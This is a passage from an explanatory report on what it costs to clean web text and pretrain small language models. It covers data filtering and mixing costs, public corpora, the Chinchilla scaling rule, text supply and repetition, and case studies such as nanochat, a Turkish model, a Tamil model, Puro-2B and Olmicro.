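New data usually arrives during a model's development, and repeating every mixture trial each time would be wasteful. Chen and colleagues fixed the proportions among the unchanged categories and tested only the rest. Over five updates, this took 74% fewer trials and kept 95% of the benefit. With the best mixture found this way, a model reached a given level of performance in a third of the training steps it needed with the sources in their natural proportions. For an organisation about to spend $1 million on training, a good mixture may be worth far more than the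 trials cost.

### What the work costs

Filtering all 104 snapshots for Dolma 3 took about 1,030 hours on large rented machines and cost about $11,300, or $109 per snapshot. Those machines have 128 processors each, so the price was just under nine cents per processor-hour. The table applies that rate to the speeds that Gowtham and colleagues measured, multiplied by ten to cover a snapshot's 100,000 files:

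| Step | Program | Processor-hours per snapshot | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | FLUX | 1,380 | $120 |
| Extraction | Resiliparse | 2,120 | $180 |
| Extraction | Trafilatura | 15,100 | $1,300 |
| Rule-based filtering | FLUX | 485 | $40 |
| Rule-based filtering | FineWeb | 1,810 | $160 |
| Rule-based filtering | DCLM | 3,557 | $300 |

FineWeb and DCLM filter text at the same speed per terabyte, and FLUX is about six times faster than either. FineWeb's filtering took half as long as DCLM's because its extraction step had left half as much text to filter. Gowtham and colleagues were comparing their own program, FLUX, with its rivals, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference in speed.

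Deduplication takes additional computing time. For 4.5 terabytes of text, NVIDIA's *Curating Trillion-Token Datasets* gives a time of 37 hours on ordinary processors, or three hours on the GPUs that the company sells. An older paper on an Arabic model project, *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022), reports that the whole cleaning process took 381 hours on 768 processors for 21 snapshots and some smaller collections. At nine cents per processor-hour, that would be about $1,200 per snapshot.

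A careful individual could therefore clean one snapshot for a few hundred dollars to $1,500. Bara's estimate for a "full analysis" of Common Crawl is much higher, at $10,000 to $50,000 on one cloud service and $100,000 or more on Amazon's. He doesn't define a full analysis, and his upper figure includes transfer fees that Common Crawl's users don't have to pay. If he means the whole archive, his lower range is reasonable. Extracting 104 snapshots with Resiliparse would cost about $19,000 at the rates above, and filtering them cost Ettinger and colleagues $11,300.

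Testing which data to use can cost more than cleaning it. Each of the tiny models used to test data mixes for Olmo 3 needs perhaps an hour or two on a single GPU, so a thousand of them would cost only a few thousand dollars. Larger tests cost more. To choose mathematics data for a later stage of training, Ettinger and colleagues made 80 test runs, typically on 10 billion tokens each. If those runs used the smaller, seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, they would have cost about $650 each at the training speed the team reports and $2 per GPU-hour, or $52,000 for mathematics alone. Five rounds of tests on the full mix for that stage, at 100 billion tokens a round, would add at least $33,000.

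The balance was similar for Noor several years earlier. Its team used 16,800 GPU-hours for preliminary experiments, some to choose the data. The experiments consumed more than four times as much electricity as the cleaning, and about half as many GPU-hours as training the largest model. Held and his colleagues needed just over 1,000 small trials for the current Marin corpus because they wanted proportions for 200 categories (40 topics at five quality levels).

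Salaries probably cost more than all of this. *Olmo 3* credits 14 people with work on data curation tools and experiments. They also did other work, but a start-up with a $1 million budget could not pay a team of that size for a year.

### Downloading a finished corpus

A small team can avoid most of this work, because several organisations publish their cleaned text. These are the main English collections, with sizes as published:

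| Corpus | Publisher | Year | Tokens (trillions) | Made from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Hugging Face | 2024 | 15 | 96 snapshots |
| FineWeb-Edu | Hugging Face | 2024 | 1.3 | Educational pages from FineWeb |
| DCLM | Universities and companies | 2024 | 3.8 | 89 snapshots |
| Dolma 3, full pool | Allen Institute | 2025 | 9.3 | 104 snapshots, academic papers, code |
| Dolma 3, final mix | Allen Institute | 2025 | 5.9 | The best of the pool, with repeats |

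The largest dataset is not necessarily the most useful. FineWeb has had rule-based filtering but no quality classifier, and it contains copies of the same pages from different snapshots. The Dolma 3 mix is closest to ready for use because the proportions of its sources are already set.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC combines filtered Common Crawl pages with synthetic data, mostly web text that a model has rewritten. Ettinger and colleagues tested five kinds of its synthetic text and found that only one, a set of questions and answers, was better than ordinary web pages. For other languages, the main choices are FineWeb2, Hugging Face's multilingual counterpart to FineWeb, and the collections from HPLT, a European Union language technology project.

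Teams that build on these corpora often do little more than combine them. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes a small model whose developers tried several blends of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM and settled on 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. FineWeb-Edu gave better results on tests of academic knowledge, while DCLM added more conversational writing. Marin switched to a mixture based on Nemotron-CC partway through training its eight-billion-parameter model, when the project turned out to have more time than planned.

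Dataset licences are generally permissive. Marin found 152 datasets whose creators had either given them a broadly permissive licence or explicitly allowed model training, and it uses only datasets that meet this standard. But a permissive licence on a collection does not determine who owns the pages in it. Developers who want to resolve that too can use openly licensed text, such as the eight terabytes in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025).

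Synthetic data can come with licence terms set by the company whose model wrote it. Ettinger and colleagues liked a set of mathematics pages that Llama had rewritten, but Llama's licence restricted how the pages could be used, so they had Qwen 3 rewrite them again and used that version.

### Relying on a few publishers

Marin's 152 datasets contained 18.7 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Held reports that most of the tokens came from four publishers: the Allen Institute, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and HPLT. Dozens of smaller contributors supplied the rest, which included books, mathematics problems and drawings written as code. Marin also lists the English part of Common Corpus, which has about one trillion tokens.

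The four publishers all draw on general public archives such as Common Crawl, so they are less independent than they look. Removing duplicates across the whole collection cut it by 2.13 trillion tokens, or about 8%. The true overlap may be larger, because the search for duplicates can miss copies of the same page when two programs extract its text differently.

The pipelines also use similar quality classifiers. Dolma 3's classifier was trained on the same two sources of good examples as DCLM's, plus some chat conversations, and FLUX uses DCLM's classifier directly. If these classifiers undervalue some kind of writing, such as local news or informal speech, many models will be trained on too little of it. Reuse also spreads errors, as happened when Marin downloaded the GSM8K questions.

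If the publishers stopped releasing corpora, teams could afford to store copies of the existing ones and keep training on them, but the data would become outdated. Dolma 3's web pages, for example, end in December 2024.

Marin deliberately does not republish other people's data. Its software downloads each dataset from the original publisher, so if a creator withdraws text, Marin loses it too. The Stack v3, a collection of program code from Hugging Face, is regularly updated to remove the work of programmers who ask to be left out. Held accepts that, as a result, nobody will be able to reproduce Marin's corpus exactly. A team that keeps its own copy can still reproduce its corpus, but it also keeps text that people have asked to have removed.

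A successor, such as a university group, could take over the routine work fairly cheaply. The raw crawl would still be available, and Hugging Face, the Allen Institute and Marin have published their code. At the rates above, extracting and filtering a new snapshot every month with the faster programs would cost a few thousand dollars a year. Deduplication and at least one engineer's salary would be extra.

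The experiments would be much harder to replace. Small teams currently get the results of thousands of trial runs for free, and those results go out of date as models and training methods change. NVIDIA has a reason to keep paying for such work, because people who train models buy its chips. The Allen Institute is a non-profit and HPLT depends on public money, so their contributions could end if their funding changes.

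## How much training does a given budget buy, and does the text run out?

A start-up that splits its budget between model size and text in the usual way can download more clean English text than it can afford to train on. Many developers now deliberately choose a different split, and they can then run short of good text on a budget of less than $100,000.

### From dollars to operations

Training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP. Predicting one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation, or four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to six.

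This estimate assumes that an H100 costs $2 an hour, as before, and does 400 trillion useful operations a second. The chip's top speed for this kind of work is nearly 1,000 trillion, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. One dollar then pays for half an hour, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that rate, the computing for GPT-3 (175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens) would cost about $440,000 today.

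### The Chinchilla rule

The same money can pay for a large model trained on little text or a small model trained on a lot. Before 2022, developers mostly chose the larger model. They trained most large models on about 300 billion tokens regardless of parameter count, according to *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026). GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

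In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, looked for the best balance by fitting a formula to the results of more than 400 models. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives the formula for the loss as

E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because the next word is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the text grows. With the budget fixed, a larger N means a smaller D, so the best choice is the point where moving money from one to the other no longer helps. The exponents α and β came out nearly equal, which means that a team with more money should increase both in about the same proportion.

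The best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla performed better than the company's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large and took about as much computing to train. This well-known ratio is only a rough guide. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a calibration based on real runs that does not follow cleanly from the fitted formula.

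### How later work has revised it

Researchers still disagree about whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant as budgets grow. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues from theory that both exponents should be one third, which would keep the ratio constant, and finds support in the Chinchilla results and the newer Farseer training runs. *Skaling* (2026) also uses the Farseer data but concludes that the ratio falls as compute increases. It estimates 20 to 40 tokens per parameter for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (about $28 million at the rate above), while a Chinchilla-type formula fitted to the same data gives about 380. Following the falling trend back to a $10,000 run gives roughly 50 to 130.

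Predictions depend on both the formula and the experiments used to fit it. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fitted a law that also accounts for how much text the model processes between adjustments, and its best model sizes agreed with those from a Chinchilla-type fit only over a narrow range of budgets. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) found that 13 of 24 published designs had not tried a wide enough range of ratios of text to model size to support predictions about larger runs.

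The rule of 20 tokens per parameter also depends on how the software splits text into tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that the optimal number of bytes per parameter is stable across tokenizations. A team whose software breaks Thai or Arabic words into many small pieces should aim for more than 20 tokens per parameter, because each token contains less text.

The exact ratio matters less for budgeting than these disagreements suggest. If the one-third exponents are right and the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, a team that uses 100 could have trained a model about as good for a fifth less money.

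### What each budget buys

The table applies the 20-to-1 rule at $2 an hour and at $2.95, a price from late November 2026:

| Budget | Parameters at $2 (billions) | Tokens at $2 (billions) | Parameters at $2.95 (billions) | Tokens at $2.95 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 7.75 | 155 | 6.4 | 128 |
| $100,000 | 24.5 | 490 | 20 | 403 |
| $1 million | 77.5 | 1,550 | 64 | 1,280 |
| $10 million | 245 | 4,900 | 202 | 4,030 |
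| $100 million | 775 | 15,500 | 638 | 12,800 |

Ten times the money buys only about three times the parameters and three times the text, because the cost depends on the two multiplied together. With scaling exponents of one third, that tenfold increase removes only about a third of the loss that training can remove.

Two dollars an hour was a fair price in 2025 but is low for late 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts completed rentals from specialist cloud companies at $2.74 in mid-October 2026 and the median advertised price at $3.53. The $2.95 figure comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and the composite price in SemiAnalysis' *GPU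 Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* is close, at $2.82.

At $2.95, a dollar buys about a third less computing, but the model and the text each shrink by only 18%. That price may not last, as The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips.

Renting a newer chip would not necessarily help. In late November, the H100's successor, the B200, rented for $9.52 an hour, more than three times the H100's price, and SemiAnalysis says H100s can still be the best value for training.

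### Where English text runs out

Under the 20-to-1 rule, there is enough public English text for any small organisation. A $10 million run needs 4.9 trillion tokens, and Dolma 3 has 8.14 trillion tokens of cleaned web pages, enough for a run of about $28 million. Strictly filtered text runs out sooner, since FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens are only enough for a run of about $700,000.

But the rule only covers how to get the best model for a given training budget, not the cost of using the model afterwards. A model half the size costs about half as much each time someone uses it, so developers train small models on far more text than they would under the rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of the smallest Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, which Meta trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

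The one-third exponents give an idea of the price of a smaller model that is just as good:

| Size relative to the 20-to-1 model | Text needed | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 × | 1 × |
| One half | 2.5 × | 1.2 × |
| One quarter | 14 × | 3.6 × |
| One eighth or less | No amount is enough | – |

Halving the model's size is worthwhile for anyone with many users. Shrinking it much further uses up text very quickly, and below one eighth of the original size the model is too small to match the full-size one.

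Even with few users, a small organisation may want a small model because it will run on cheap hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a two-billion-parameter model takes up four gigabytes and fits on a laptop. Training it on nine trillion tokens would cost about $150,000. The same money would train a 30-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, which would probably be better but would need about 60 gigabytes of memory.

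Nine trillion tokens is more English web text than Dolma 3 contains. The next table shows how much a developer would spend, at $2 an hour, to train on each of the main English collections once:

| Corpus | Tokens (trillions) | Model sized by the 20-to-1 rule | Model with 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 | $700,000 | $22,000 |
| DCLM | 3.8 | $6 million | $63,000 |
| Dolma 3 web pages | 8.14 | $28 million | $136,000 |
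| FineWeb | 15 | $94 million | $250,000 |

A start-up could train a small model on all of the best-filtered text for a small part of its budget. It could then move on to FineWeb, which is larger but less carefully filtered.

Individuals and small laboratories are less likely to run out of text. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens for under $7,000. They had far more data than they could afford to use, so they had to choose which datasets to leave out.

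### Smaller languages and specialised fields

Text can run out much sooner in languages other than English. Arabic makes up about 0.6% of Common Crawl's pages, while FLUX's language check classed about a third of the pages it examined as English. If Arabic pages are about as long as English ones and survive cleaning at the same rate, the 104 snapshots behind Dolma 3 would yield roughly 145 billion tokens of Arabic. By the 20-to-1 rule, that is enough to train a seven-billion-parameter model, which would cost about $9,000.

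The limit falls steeply as the amount of text shrinks, because less text also means a smaller model. For a language with a tenth as much text as Arabic, the text would run out at about $90. The same arithmetic applies to contract law or veterinary medicine if a developer trains only on writing from that field. Most developers would mix in English or general text, which adds fluency and general knowledge but little about the field.

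### Training on the same text again

A developer who runs out of text can train on it more than once, as the developers of GPT-3 and Olmo 3 did with their best sources.

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. They trained hundreds of models on limited text, with different numbers of passes, and extended the Chinchilla formula to count repeated tokens at a discount. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass, the training is worth about as much as

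U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

fresh tokens. The early repeats lose little. Four passes are worth about 3.7 passes' worth of new text, seven are worth 6.0, and 16 are worth 10.6. The total can never exceed about 16, however long training continues.

For Arabic, four passes over 145 billion tokens would be worth about 540 billion fresh ones, enough for a 27-billion-parameter model costing about $130,000. Repetition would therefore raise the limit more than tenfold. It would also help the two-billion-parameter English model. Eight or nine passes over FineWeb-Edu would be worth about nine trillion fresh tokens, at a cost of $184,000 instead of $150,000. That is a long extrapolation, since Muennighoff and colleagues' runs went up to only 900 billion tokens.

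Newer work suggests that developers can get more out of repeated text if they adjust the training method. The ten-pass result in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* depended on a stronger setting to discourage memorisation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues raised a similar setting to about 30 times its usual value and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that this method, using 200 million tokens of text, could match a standard one given five times as much. They assumed that computing was plentiful and text scarce, but most small organisations have the opposite problem. The method may suit a national institute that has time on a supercomputer and only a few billion tokens in its own language.

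The order of the text can also affect how much a model learns. Luo and colleagues sorted the text within each dataset so that the higher-rated documents came later in training. Engineers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of a run, which would have reduced the effect of the best documents. The team instead kept the adjustments steady for the last stretch and averaged six saved copies of the model. They estimate that randomly ordered text would have needed 2.4 times the budget to match the result, with sorting alone accounting for a factor of 1.65. The method needs no extra text and almost no extra computing. However, these figures come from one model and one set of 15 tests.

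### How much public text exists

In the best-known estimate, from 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure accounts for text quality and some repetition. The researchers expected developers to have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

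Common Crawl holds only part of that stock, but the total is far more than any small organisation needs. Under the 20-to-1 rule, training once on 300 trillion tokens would cost about $37 billion, so the global supply of text is a concern only for the leading developers.

### What the table leaves out

The table's prices assume one perfect run on chips that work at a steady speed. Real runs can cost more. By the 6ND rule, the main pretraining stage of Olmo 3's larger model comes to about $1.5 million, but training took 47 days on 1,024 GPUs, which would have cost $2.3 million at the same hourly price. Those 47 days also include two shorter training stages and probably some interruptions. If a team finds a fault in the data too late and has to repeat the whole run, it can afford a model only 70% as large as the table suggests.

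Trials can cost far more than the 6ND rule implies, because training small models often uses large chips inefficiently. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a 486-million-parameter model on eight billion tokens takes about 45 hours on a B200. Under the 6ND rule, that run would cost $32, but at the roughly $14 an hour implied by the paper's figures, it costs about $625. A start-up could pay for a hundred such trials, but an individual could not. Lin and colleagues needed feedback on 25,600 proposed changes to training methods, and testing them all would have cost over $16 million. They had a language model predict most of the results and ran real tests on only a small selection.

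Salaries come out of the same budget. If a start-up with $1 million pays three engineers $150,000 each, it has $550,000 left for computing, enough to train a model with 57 billion parameters instead of 77.5 billion.

The table also assumes that a team can rent exactly the hours it needs. GPUs in a large run must exchange results after every adjustment to the model, so they need fast connections and must all be available at once. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis found it hard to rent even 64 H100s together, and half the providers it asked had sold out. Most large providers prefer contracts of at least a year. At $2.35 an hour, a year's contract for 1,024 GPUs costs about $21 million, although a $1 million run would need them for only about three weeks. For $1 million, a start-up could rent 48 GPUs for a year, but it would wait most of that time for one model.

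With cheaper hardware, some teams can get much more training per dollar than the table shows. Luo and colleagues trained on RTX 5090s, chips sold mainly for gaming, and saved time by doing much of the arithmetic at lower precision. Each chip did about half the useful work per second assumed for an H100 in the table, at less than a sixth of the hourly price, so a dollar bought more than three times as much training. They began with 24 chips, and an investment firm helped them expand to 96.

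## What have small teams trained on public data, and what did it cost?

Small teams have trained language models on public text for about $70 to several million dollars. The cheapest are about as capable as OpenAI's best model in 2019, while the most expensive can solve competition mathematics and write working programs. The published costs are hard to compare because some cover a single successful run and others cover all of a project's spending.

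### Repeating GPT-2 for under $100

GPT-2, the 2019 predecessor of GPT-3, had 1.6 billion parameters. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that it cost about $43,000 to train (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at $8 per chip per hour.

In January 2026 Karpathy matched GPT-2 with nanochat, his open program for training small chat models. Training took 3.04 hours on one machine with eight H100s and cost about $73. He compared the models by CORE, a combined score on 22 tests. His model scored 0.2585 and GPT-2 scores 0.2565. By 5 February further changes had cut the training time to 2.76 hours, which would cost about $66 at the same hourly rate.

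The cost of reaching GPT-2's level has therefore fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. This is mainly because training took Karpathy 24 chip-hours, compared with OpenAI's 5,376, and only a little because the hourly price of a chip fell. His write-up, *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, credits faster chips, better software, better training methods and better data. That data was FineWeb-Edu, which comes from Common Crawl.

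The NanoGPT speedrun, a programming contest, gives an idea of how much better methods alone can speed up training. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on a machine with eight H100s. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a gain of roughly sixfold a year on the same kind of hardware. Some of that gain probably comes from tuning for one narrow target, and METR warns that training such a small model is likely to be very different from training one with more than 100 billion parameters.

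A model at GPT-2's level writes fluent paragraphs but gets many facts wrong, so it is mainly useful for teaching and experiments. The $73 covers only the final run, not the trials that led to it.

### A Turkish model for $286

*ufakzeka-1* (Teke, 2026) reports the cost of a one-person project to train a Turkish chat model with 151 million parameters on 13.5 billion tokens of text. Most of the text was Turkish web pages from a filtered version of FineWeb2, text from a second web crawl, educational PDFs, Wikipedia and synthetic text. For the last stage, Teke added the August 2026 edition of Turkish Wikipedia and pages from two 2026 Common Crawl snapshots so that the model would know about recent events.

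Pretraining took 16.6 hours on a single H100 and cost about $66. The whole project cost $286: $237 for rented computing, $37 for other companies' models to write and grade examples, and $12 for a notebook service. More than three quarters of the money went on post-training and testing. The bills don't include Teke's time or list any charge for the AI assistant that wrote and ran the code.

Testing cost so much partly because small models' scores vary by chance. Teke trained one version three times on identical data, changing only the random starting point, and the copies scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness. That range is nearly as wide as the range across the last fourteen versions, which scored from 75 to 82 with different recipes. A team that trains each version once could easily mistake a chance difference for an improvement. Teke switched to training each version three times, which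 triples the cost of every comparison.

On tests of simple science questions and everyday cause and effect, the model came within three points of two Turkish models five times its size, though its grammar was weaker. Teke describes it as a research model, not an assistant. It invents facts, cannot write code and can replace a correct answer with a wrong one while checking it. When asked to confirm that 45 × 12 is 540, it calculated 540 and then wrote 650. In a trial of 50 messages typed the way people normally type, an AI assistant rated 27 of the model's replies good, 9 weak and 14 bad.

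### A Tamil model from a $13,900 project

A larger project for Tamil faced the shortage of text common to smaller languages. In *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) describe a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens of text. They had capped pretraining at $5,000 and chose the model's size using the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The run took 149 hours on eight H100s and cost about $4,765.

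Tamil made up 58% of the text, and most of the rest was English, mathematics and code. The Tamil came mainly from public collections of web pages, with some Wikipedia, old literature and scanned books. The Tamil collections added up to about 65.5 billion tokens before duplicates were removed. Most of them come from the same few crawls, so only 13.9 billion tokens of native Tamil remained after several rounds of removing duplicates. To reach the 29 billion tokens they wanted, Kumaresan and colleagues trained on the web text about 2.2 times and the best sources up to four times.

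They also tried to find text that the web lacks. For an earlier model, they ran text recognition on more than 625,000 scanned pages. Much of the output was damaged, and their filters for damaged text sometimes rejected good text too. Two of the team checked 41 passages that one filter had rejected and found that 37 were usable Tamil. Scanned text made up only about 2% of the data in the main training stage.

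A better tokenizer, the software that splits words into tokens, helped more. The one that comes with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 breaks an average Tamil word into 9.44 tokens, while the one Kumaresan and colleagues built uses 1.55. With Qwen's tokenizer, the same 50 billion tokens would have covered about a sixth as much Tamil. The team expects that Qwen's count is high partly because its tokenizer cuts words at their vowel signs, but they did not measure how much this matters.

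The project's total of $13,900 includes the cost of that earlier model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and never worked well. Attempts to train it on rented machines failed for about three weeks, and one machine shut down before the team had copied the final version, so they had to repeat the last 4,221 steps. Even after they tripled the number of example conversations, the finished model gave usable replies to only 8 of 100 test prompts. For the second model, a program copied the latest version to another computer every two hours, and the run finished without a restart.

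The model can chat in Tamil script, in Tamil typed with Latin letters and in English, and it runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU. Translation is its strongest skill. It scored higher than Sarvam-1, an Indian model of similar size trained on about 4 trillion tokens in eleven languages. The model is unreliable on facts and does not always refuse harmful requests. The $13,900 covers computing credits and paid services but not the work of three people from December 2025, when data collection began, to October 2026.

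### Puro-2B: 1.4 trillion tokens for $6,900

Puro-2B, which a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing described in August 2026, is slightly smaller than the Tamil model but was trained on 28 times as much text. Luo and colleagues put the computing cost at $6,891, less than 1.5 times that of the Tamil run.

They trained it in two phases on RTX 5090 gaming cards:

| Phase | Tokens (billions) | Chips | Days | GPU-hours | Cost |
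|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 438.8 | 24 | 10.4 | 6,009 | $1,840 |
| Second | 960.0 | 96 | 7.2 | 16,505 | $5,050 |
| Both | 1,398.8 | – | 17.6 | 22,514 | $6,890 |

Nearly all the text came from collections that other organisations had already cleaned. About half was Common Crawl pages that NVIDIA had filtered or rewritten. English Wikipedia supplied 8.7 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the total, all in the second phase of training. The first phase was 73% English text, to build broad knowledge. In the second phase, English fell to 59%, while mathematics rose from 7% to 18% and code from 8% to nearly 12%.

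The team chose among the collections by giving a 600-million-parameter model extra training on each candidate and comparing the results. When a collection came with quality scores, they tested samples from different parts of the ranking. The sample from the best-scored part of DCLM came third out of 39 and the sample from the next part came eleventh, so they kept only about the top 5% of DCLM.

The finished model is a base model, so it has not been trained to act as an assistant. It solves 60% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 31% of a set of short programming tasks. Its average score over 15 tests is 57.8, about three points below that of a Qwen 2.5 model of similar size from 2024.

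### Where Puro-2B's savings came from

Luo and colleagues estimated four savings separately:

| Change | Compared with | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming cards | H200 data-centre chips | 2.8 × |
| Mostly 8-bit arithmetic | 16-bit arithmetic | 1.34 × |
| MuonH training method | Ordinary Muon | 1.19 × |
| Sorted text and averaged copies | Randomly ordered text | 2.4 × |

Each gain has a different baseline, so multiplying them to get a total of more than tenfold is unreliable. The team also measured the second and third gains on runs with far less text per parameter than the actual training run.

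The first gain comes from the RTX 5090's lower price. The team counted it at $0.31 an hour, against $4.00 for an H200, which has nearly five times the peak speed. NVIDIA turns off direct transfers between gaming cards like the RTX 5090, so data has to pass through the computer's main memory. The team installed a modified driver that restored direct transfers and raised the one-way speed from 31.5 to 56 gigabytes per second. They made a similar change for transfers between machines but withheld the details because of NVIDIA's licence terms. The recipe also works with standard drivers, but more slowly.

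Eight-bit numbers take up half the usual space, so the chip can process them faster. Using them for 72% of the calculations made training 1.36 times as fast. The lower precision made the model slightly worse, equivalent to training with about 2% less computing.

MuonH builds on Muon, a method for calculating the direction and size of each adjustment to a model's parameters during training. As training goes on, the parameters tend to grow, so an adjustment of the same size has less effect. MuonH holds each block of parameters at a fixed overall size, which keeps the relative size of the adjustments on the schedule the engineers chose. In a test with a 170-million-parameter model, Muon reached a loss of 3.073 and MuonH reached 3.029. When the team made ordinary Muon follow the same relative schedule, it reached 3.030, so nearly all of the gain seems to come from the schedule.

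Of the team's changes in method, sorting the training text and averaging copies of the model saved late in training brought the largest gain. Some of that gain may not be real, because the text used later in training could contain test questions and the team did not check the whole corpus for them. But an advantage remained after the same further training in mathematics and code, when the model trained on sorted text scored 76.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.1% for the one trained on randomly ordered text.

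### What $6,900 leaves out

The $6,900 figure is based on a rental equivalent, which Luo and colleagues calculated by spreading the cost of their own hardware and electricity over five years. There is no large public rental market for gaming cards because NVIDIA's licence restricts their use in data centres. On the five-year basis, a machine with eight cards costs $1,763 a month, or about $106,000 in total. The 12 machines in the second phase would cost nearly $1.3 million, and the low hourly price holds only if the machines are in constant use.

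The team did not have to pay all of that itself, because Yanfu Investments, the firm that helped expand its cluster, provided computing for the project. The same training would cost about $23,000 on H100s at $2 an hour, according to the 6ND rule (six operations per parameter per token). A team without access to cheap cards would probably need at least that much, which is just above the budget of an individual or small laboratory.

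This also affects comparisons with other models. Luo and colleagues estimate that it would cost $719,000 to repeat SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. Their estimate uses the market rate a customer would pay for H100s, $3.25 an hour, while the figure it is compared with is close to an owner's cost. Much of the gap still comes from real differences in training, since SmolLM3 is larger and had about eight times as much text. It also scores eight points higher on the same 15 tests.

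The $6,900 covers one training run with the method already settled. It excludes data preparation, trial models, failed runs, evaluation, storage, networking and salaries. The team also ran the second phase of training five more times, varying the amount or order of text, and released the resulting models. At the same hourly price, the runs that produced the released versions cost at least $16,700 in total. The trial models used to choose data would add roughly $600 if they trained as efficiently as the main model.

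### The Puro cost law

Five of those runs show what more money buys with this recipe. All started from the same first phase and used randomly ordered text in the second:

| Second-phase tokens (billions) | Total cost | Average score on 15 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | $2,160 | 52.0 |
| 120 | $2,470 | 53.2 |
| 240 | $3,100 | 54.0 |
| 480 | $4,370 | 55.5 |
| 960 | $6,890 | 56.0 |

Luo and colleagues fitted these results with the formula

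score = a + b × log₂(C − 1,840)

where C is the total cost in dollars and 1,840 is the cost of the shared first phase. The logarithm means that each doubling of second-phase spending adds the same number of points, b. From the figures in the table, b is about one. The formula matches the five scores to within about 0.2 points on average.

The $4,370 version already beat Qwen2-1.5B, a 2024 Alibaba model. The claim that a small laboratory can reach that level for less than $5,090 is based on this result. The 2.4-fold saving from sorting and averaging also comes from the formula. The best version of Puro-2B scored 57.8, and by the formula, reaching that score with randomly ordered text would cost $16,550. That is well beyond the most expensive run in the table, and the last doubling added only half a point, so the true cost could be higher.

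The formula applies only to this model at this size. It cannot predict results below $1,840, and it would mislead anyone with a much larger budget, who would do better to train a larger model. For a laboratory with a few thousand dollars that is deciding whether to spend another thousand, it is more useful than a general scaling law because it predicts test scores instead of loss.

### Runs worth hundreds of thousands of dollars

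The middle budget tier, up to $1 million, is enough to train much better small models. On 30 November 2026 the Allen Institute (Ai2) released five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. According to *Introducing Olmicro*, Ai2 used one recipe for all five so that researchers could study how models change with size. The main stage of pretraining ranged from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model to 5.07 trillion for the largest, and two later stages added 100 billion tokens each.

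The smallest model took about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight NVIDIA B300 chips. The largest took about a week on 16 such machines, or about 21,500 GPU-hours. At the late-November price of the slightly older B200, $9.52 per GPU-hour, the two runs would cost about $1,800 and $205,000. Using the 6ND rule, the largest run would cost about $120,000 on H100s at $2 per GPU-hour.

The 2.7-billion-parameter model scores 56.5 on the institute's own set of tests, about the same as SmolLM3's 56.7, though it was trained on less than half as much text. A trend line through the four smaller models predicted its score to within 0.3 points. A university group could test an idea on the small models and predict with some confidence how it would work in a model ten times the size. Ai2 also released 1,707 intermediate versions, so a group can start partway through a training run without paying for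 the earlier part.

The smaller Olmo 3 model, with seven billion parameters, also belongs in this tier. Ettinger and colleagues report that each H100 processed 7,700 tokens a second. At that rate, the model's main training stage of 5.93 trillion tokens would have taken about 214,000 GPU-hours, or about $430,000 at $2 an hour.

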